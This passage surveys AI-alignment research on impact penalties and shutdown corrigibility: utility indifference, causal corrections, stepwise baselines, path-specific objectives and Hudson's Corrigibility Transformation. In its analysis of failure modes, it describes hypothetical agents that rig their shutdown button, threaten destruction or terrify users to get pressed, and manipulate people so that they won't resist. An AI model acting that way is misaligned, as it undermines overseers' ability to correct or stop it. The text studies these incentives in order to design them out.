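A penalty can also go wrong when its denominator is very small. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, recounts that Yudkowsky once saw an impact penalty of the form X/Y on a whiteboard and realised that Y could be very close to zero in some imaginable universes. The penalty would be vast in those universes, so the agent would have spent all its effort on making tiny probabilities of such penalties even smaller.

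Suppose the maintenance agent's designer divides the two fault rates instead of subtracting them. The penalty is 0.40/0.05 = 8, but it would be 400,000 if faults occurred on one in a million idle days. Even if the agent gives only a one-in-a-million chance to a theory on which the penalty is a trillion, that theory alone adds a million to the expected penalty. Arbital therefore recommends that a penalty never grow faster than its probability shrinks.

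Armstrong and Levinstein use a ratio in one of their other measures, which asks how much data about the future an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had been on. The observer looks at a growing share of the data until the expected value of P(data | X)/P(data | not-X), or of its inverse, exceeds 10. R is the share needed, so it can't exceed 1. But a possible result with a probability of one in a million and a ratio of 100 million adds 100 to the expected value, which is enough to pass the threshold on its own. (As printed, R is also larger the *harder* the AI is to detect, so a designer would have to reverse it before subtracting it.)

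They reject Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, for a related reason. The AI is certainly on given X and certainly off given not-X, so the divergence is infinite.

### A correction for shutdown

In *Corrigibility* (2015; first released by MIRI in October 2014), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues study an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a normal goal, U_N, and a second goal, U_S, that rewards shutting down after the button is pressed. The agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button if shutting down is worth too little, and a reason to get it pressed if shutting down is worth too much.

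Armstrong's technique of *utility indifference* tries to make the two cases equally valuable. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the agent's utility after taking act a is:

```
no press:   U_N

press:      U_S + f(a)

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]
```

E[...] is an expected value. The correction f(a) replaces what the agent expects from shutting down with what it would expect given no press. Both cases are then worth E[U_N | no press; a] on average, so this is the score for a. The agent won't give up anything to change the probability of a press, but it chooses its first act as though nobody will press the button.

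Soares and colleagues give an example in which the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin scores 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Given no press, the coin must have landed heads, so building the arm scores 10, even though it doesn't make heads more likely. The correlation comes from conditioning on a common effect, here the press, as it did with the letter in XOR blackmail.

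"Corrigibility" describes this as managing the news and compares it to EDT. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to destructive acts after every disappointment so that people would press it. The strategy works even when the preferred outcome is very unlikely. If the agent held a lottery ticket and had an arm press the button unless the ticket won, the ticket would be as good to the agent as a winning one. If the arm pressed the button whatever happened, "no press" would have probability zero and f(a) would be undefined.

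### The causal correction

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but left this to future work. The simplest version replaces both conditions with interventions:

```
g(a) = E[U_N | do(no press); a] − E[U_S | do(press); a]
```

Holding the button up by fiat doesn't affect the coin, so the first term is 5 with or without the arm. However, the agent still has a reason to build the arm. It gets 10 if the coin lands heads, and if the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets the average of 5 instead of nothing. Building the arm therefore scores 7.5. To remove the incentive completely, the correction must account for how the coin actually landed.

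| Correction | Watch the coin | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on no press | 5 | 10 |
| Intervenes, then averages over the coin | 5 | 7.5 |
| Intervenes, keeping the coin's actual result | 5 | 5 |

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises two objections to a design that uses a rare random event to simulate the intervention, much like the noisy wire. A hidden device has a tiny chance of holding the button up and an equal chance of pushing it down. The agent cares about U_N only in the first case and U_S only in the second, and gives no weight to the far more likely case in which the device does nothing. Pressing or protecting the button makes no difference in the two cases the agent cares about, so it has no reason to do either.

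- **Bad bets.** Suppose the agent can see that its user is about to press the button, and someone offers it 2 if the button stays up, in return for 1 now. If U_S doesn't depend on money, the only case that matters to the agent is the one where the device holds the button up. It accepts, and almost certainly loses 1.
- **Preventing resistance.** If people press the button and it doesn't move, they may try to stop the AI with bombs. The agent cares about exactly this case, so it has a reason to manipulate people beforehand so that they won't fight back.

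The post attributes both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all the actual probability, and leaves open whether any form of indifference avoids them.

People were still arguing about this a decade later. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025) reposts MIRI's account of its attempts to build agents that accept correction. According to MIRI, one attempted repair is equivalent to an agent believing that nobody can ever press the button. After every setback, such an agent would terrify its user to get the button pressed.

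One commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* thought that a known change to utility indifference had already solved the narrow problem of switching goals. In his example, Bob is crossing London to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. If Alice's radio button goes off, he has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes to offset the difference in expected travel time. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

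This resembles the last row of the table, because the calculation starts from Bob's actual position and doesn't compensate for time he has already lost. It would still go wrong if the button could respond to a traffic jam that the calculation left out. The commenter also accepts that Bob wouldn't spend even a second preparing for a change of destination. Soares and colleagues had found the same fault in their version, whose agent wouldn't make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that machines it built would also shut down.

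Another commenter pointed to Wentworth's *A shutdown problem proposal*, which uses interventions instead of conditional probabilities. The objection there was again that an agent shouldn't have to act on false beliefs and take bad bets. Several others doubted MIRI's starting assumption that a capable agent maximises expected utility.

### Causal measures of impact

According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), later work on side effects mostly compares what an agent does with what would have happened if it had done nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) considers three baselines. Comparing the world with its starting state would penalise the maintenance agent for ordinary wear. Comparing it with a world where the agent had never acted avoids that, but can penalise a single effect many times. The paper therefore uses a *stepwise* baseline, which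 compares each act with doing nothing at that step. If the parts are worn, the fault rate is 50% whether or not the agent runs diagnostics, so running them gets no penalty.

This doesn't solve every problem with a do-nothing baseline. In a case that Arbital credits to Armstrong, two AIs share a task, and each would do all of it if the other failed. Each AI finds that the outcome would have been almost the same if it had done nothing, so neither gets much of a penalty, however large their joint effect.

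Some recent definitions build the intervention into the measure itself. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) intervenes only on the first act, lets a fixed policy choose the rest, and subtracts a reference forecast. Future events that the act makes more likely get positive values, and events it makes less likely get negative ones. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) scores the effect of an intervention on an event as:

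```
effect = f( P(event | do(act)) ) − f( P(event) )
```

The function f can give extra weight to changes near zero or one. If f leaves probabilities unchanged, running diagnostics has an effect of 0.225 − 0.225 = 0. A logarithm would emphasise changes near zero, but the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the difference would grow without limit as the original probability approached zero.

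Subtracting probabilities can also miss harm. If diagnostics broke 20 sound machines and saved 20 worn ones, the fault rate would not change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a definition that would detect this harm. It uses the probability that a different decision would have led to harm in cases where a baseline decision led to none. But the definition conditions on the agent having made the baseline decision, so it is undefined for an agent that never does.

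Designers must also choose the weight on the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a very large weight μ and lowering it until the AI did something useful, but feared that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the weight while the agent operates and gives guarantees about how often violations occur. The method builds on *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an act for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

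### Removing the incentive

A designer can leave an effect out of the agent's score instead of penalising it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) do this for parts of the world they call *delicate*, such as people's political beliefs. They score each act as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default act.

In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1. The short path is worth 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent could push him into the river. The agent calculates its score as if he stays where he is, so pushing him gains nothing and it takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. An agent with a penalty for changes to his position would also avoid pushing him, but this agent avoids it only because it has nothing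 to gain.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still cause harm even when it has no incentive to. In their simulation of a recommendation system, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the path-specific effects, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, revised in August 2026, applies a similar idea to shutdown and other changes to an agent's goal. The agent can reject any such update at no cost, and Q is the value of an act under its original goal if it does so. Its new reward is:

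```
act and reject updates:   Q(act, reject)

act and accept updates:   Q(act, reject) + δ
```

The small bonus δ makes accepting better, but the choice between acts depends only on Q. In the coin example, building the arm would score 5 minus the cost of the arm, because the calculation assumes the agent rejects the shutdown and gets nothing on tails.

An agent that always accepted updates would have no experience of rejecting them. During training, Hudson therefore lets the agent's choice to accept take effect only with some probability. Like the noisy wire, this gives rejection a positive probability, so the agent can learn its value.

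*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible futures of the same length. Under further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each length is, which is meant to stop it from resisting shutdown. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance, and that the agent may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

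Hudson proves that his method doesn't reduce an agent's performance until someone requests an update. The proof assumes that what happens after an act doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. That assumption fails if people can tell which goal an agent has and treat it accordingly, as Newcomb's predictor does. Hudson, however, expects people to be more cooperative with agents that accept correction.
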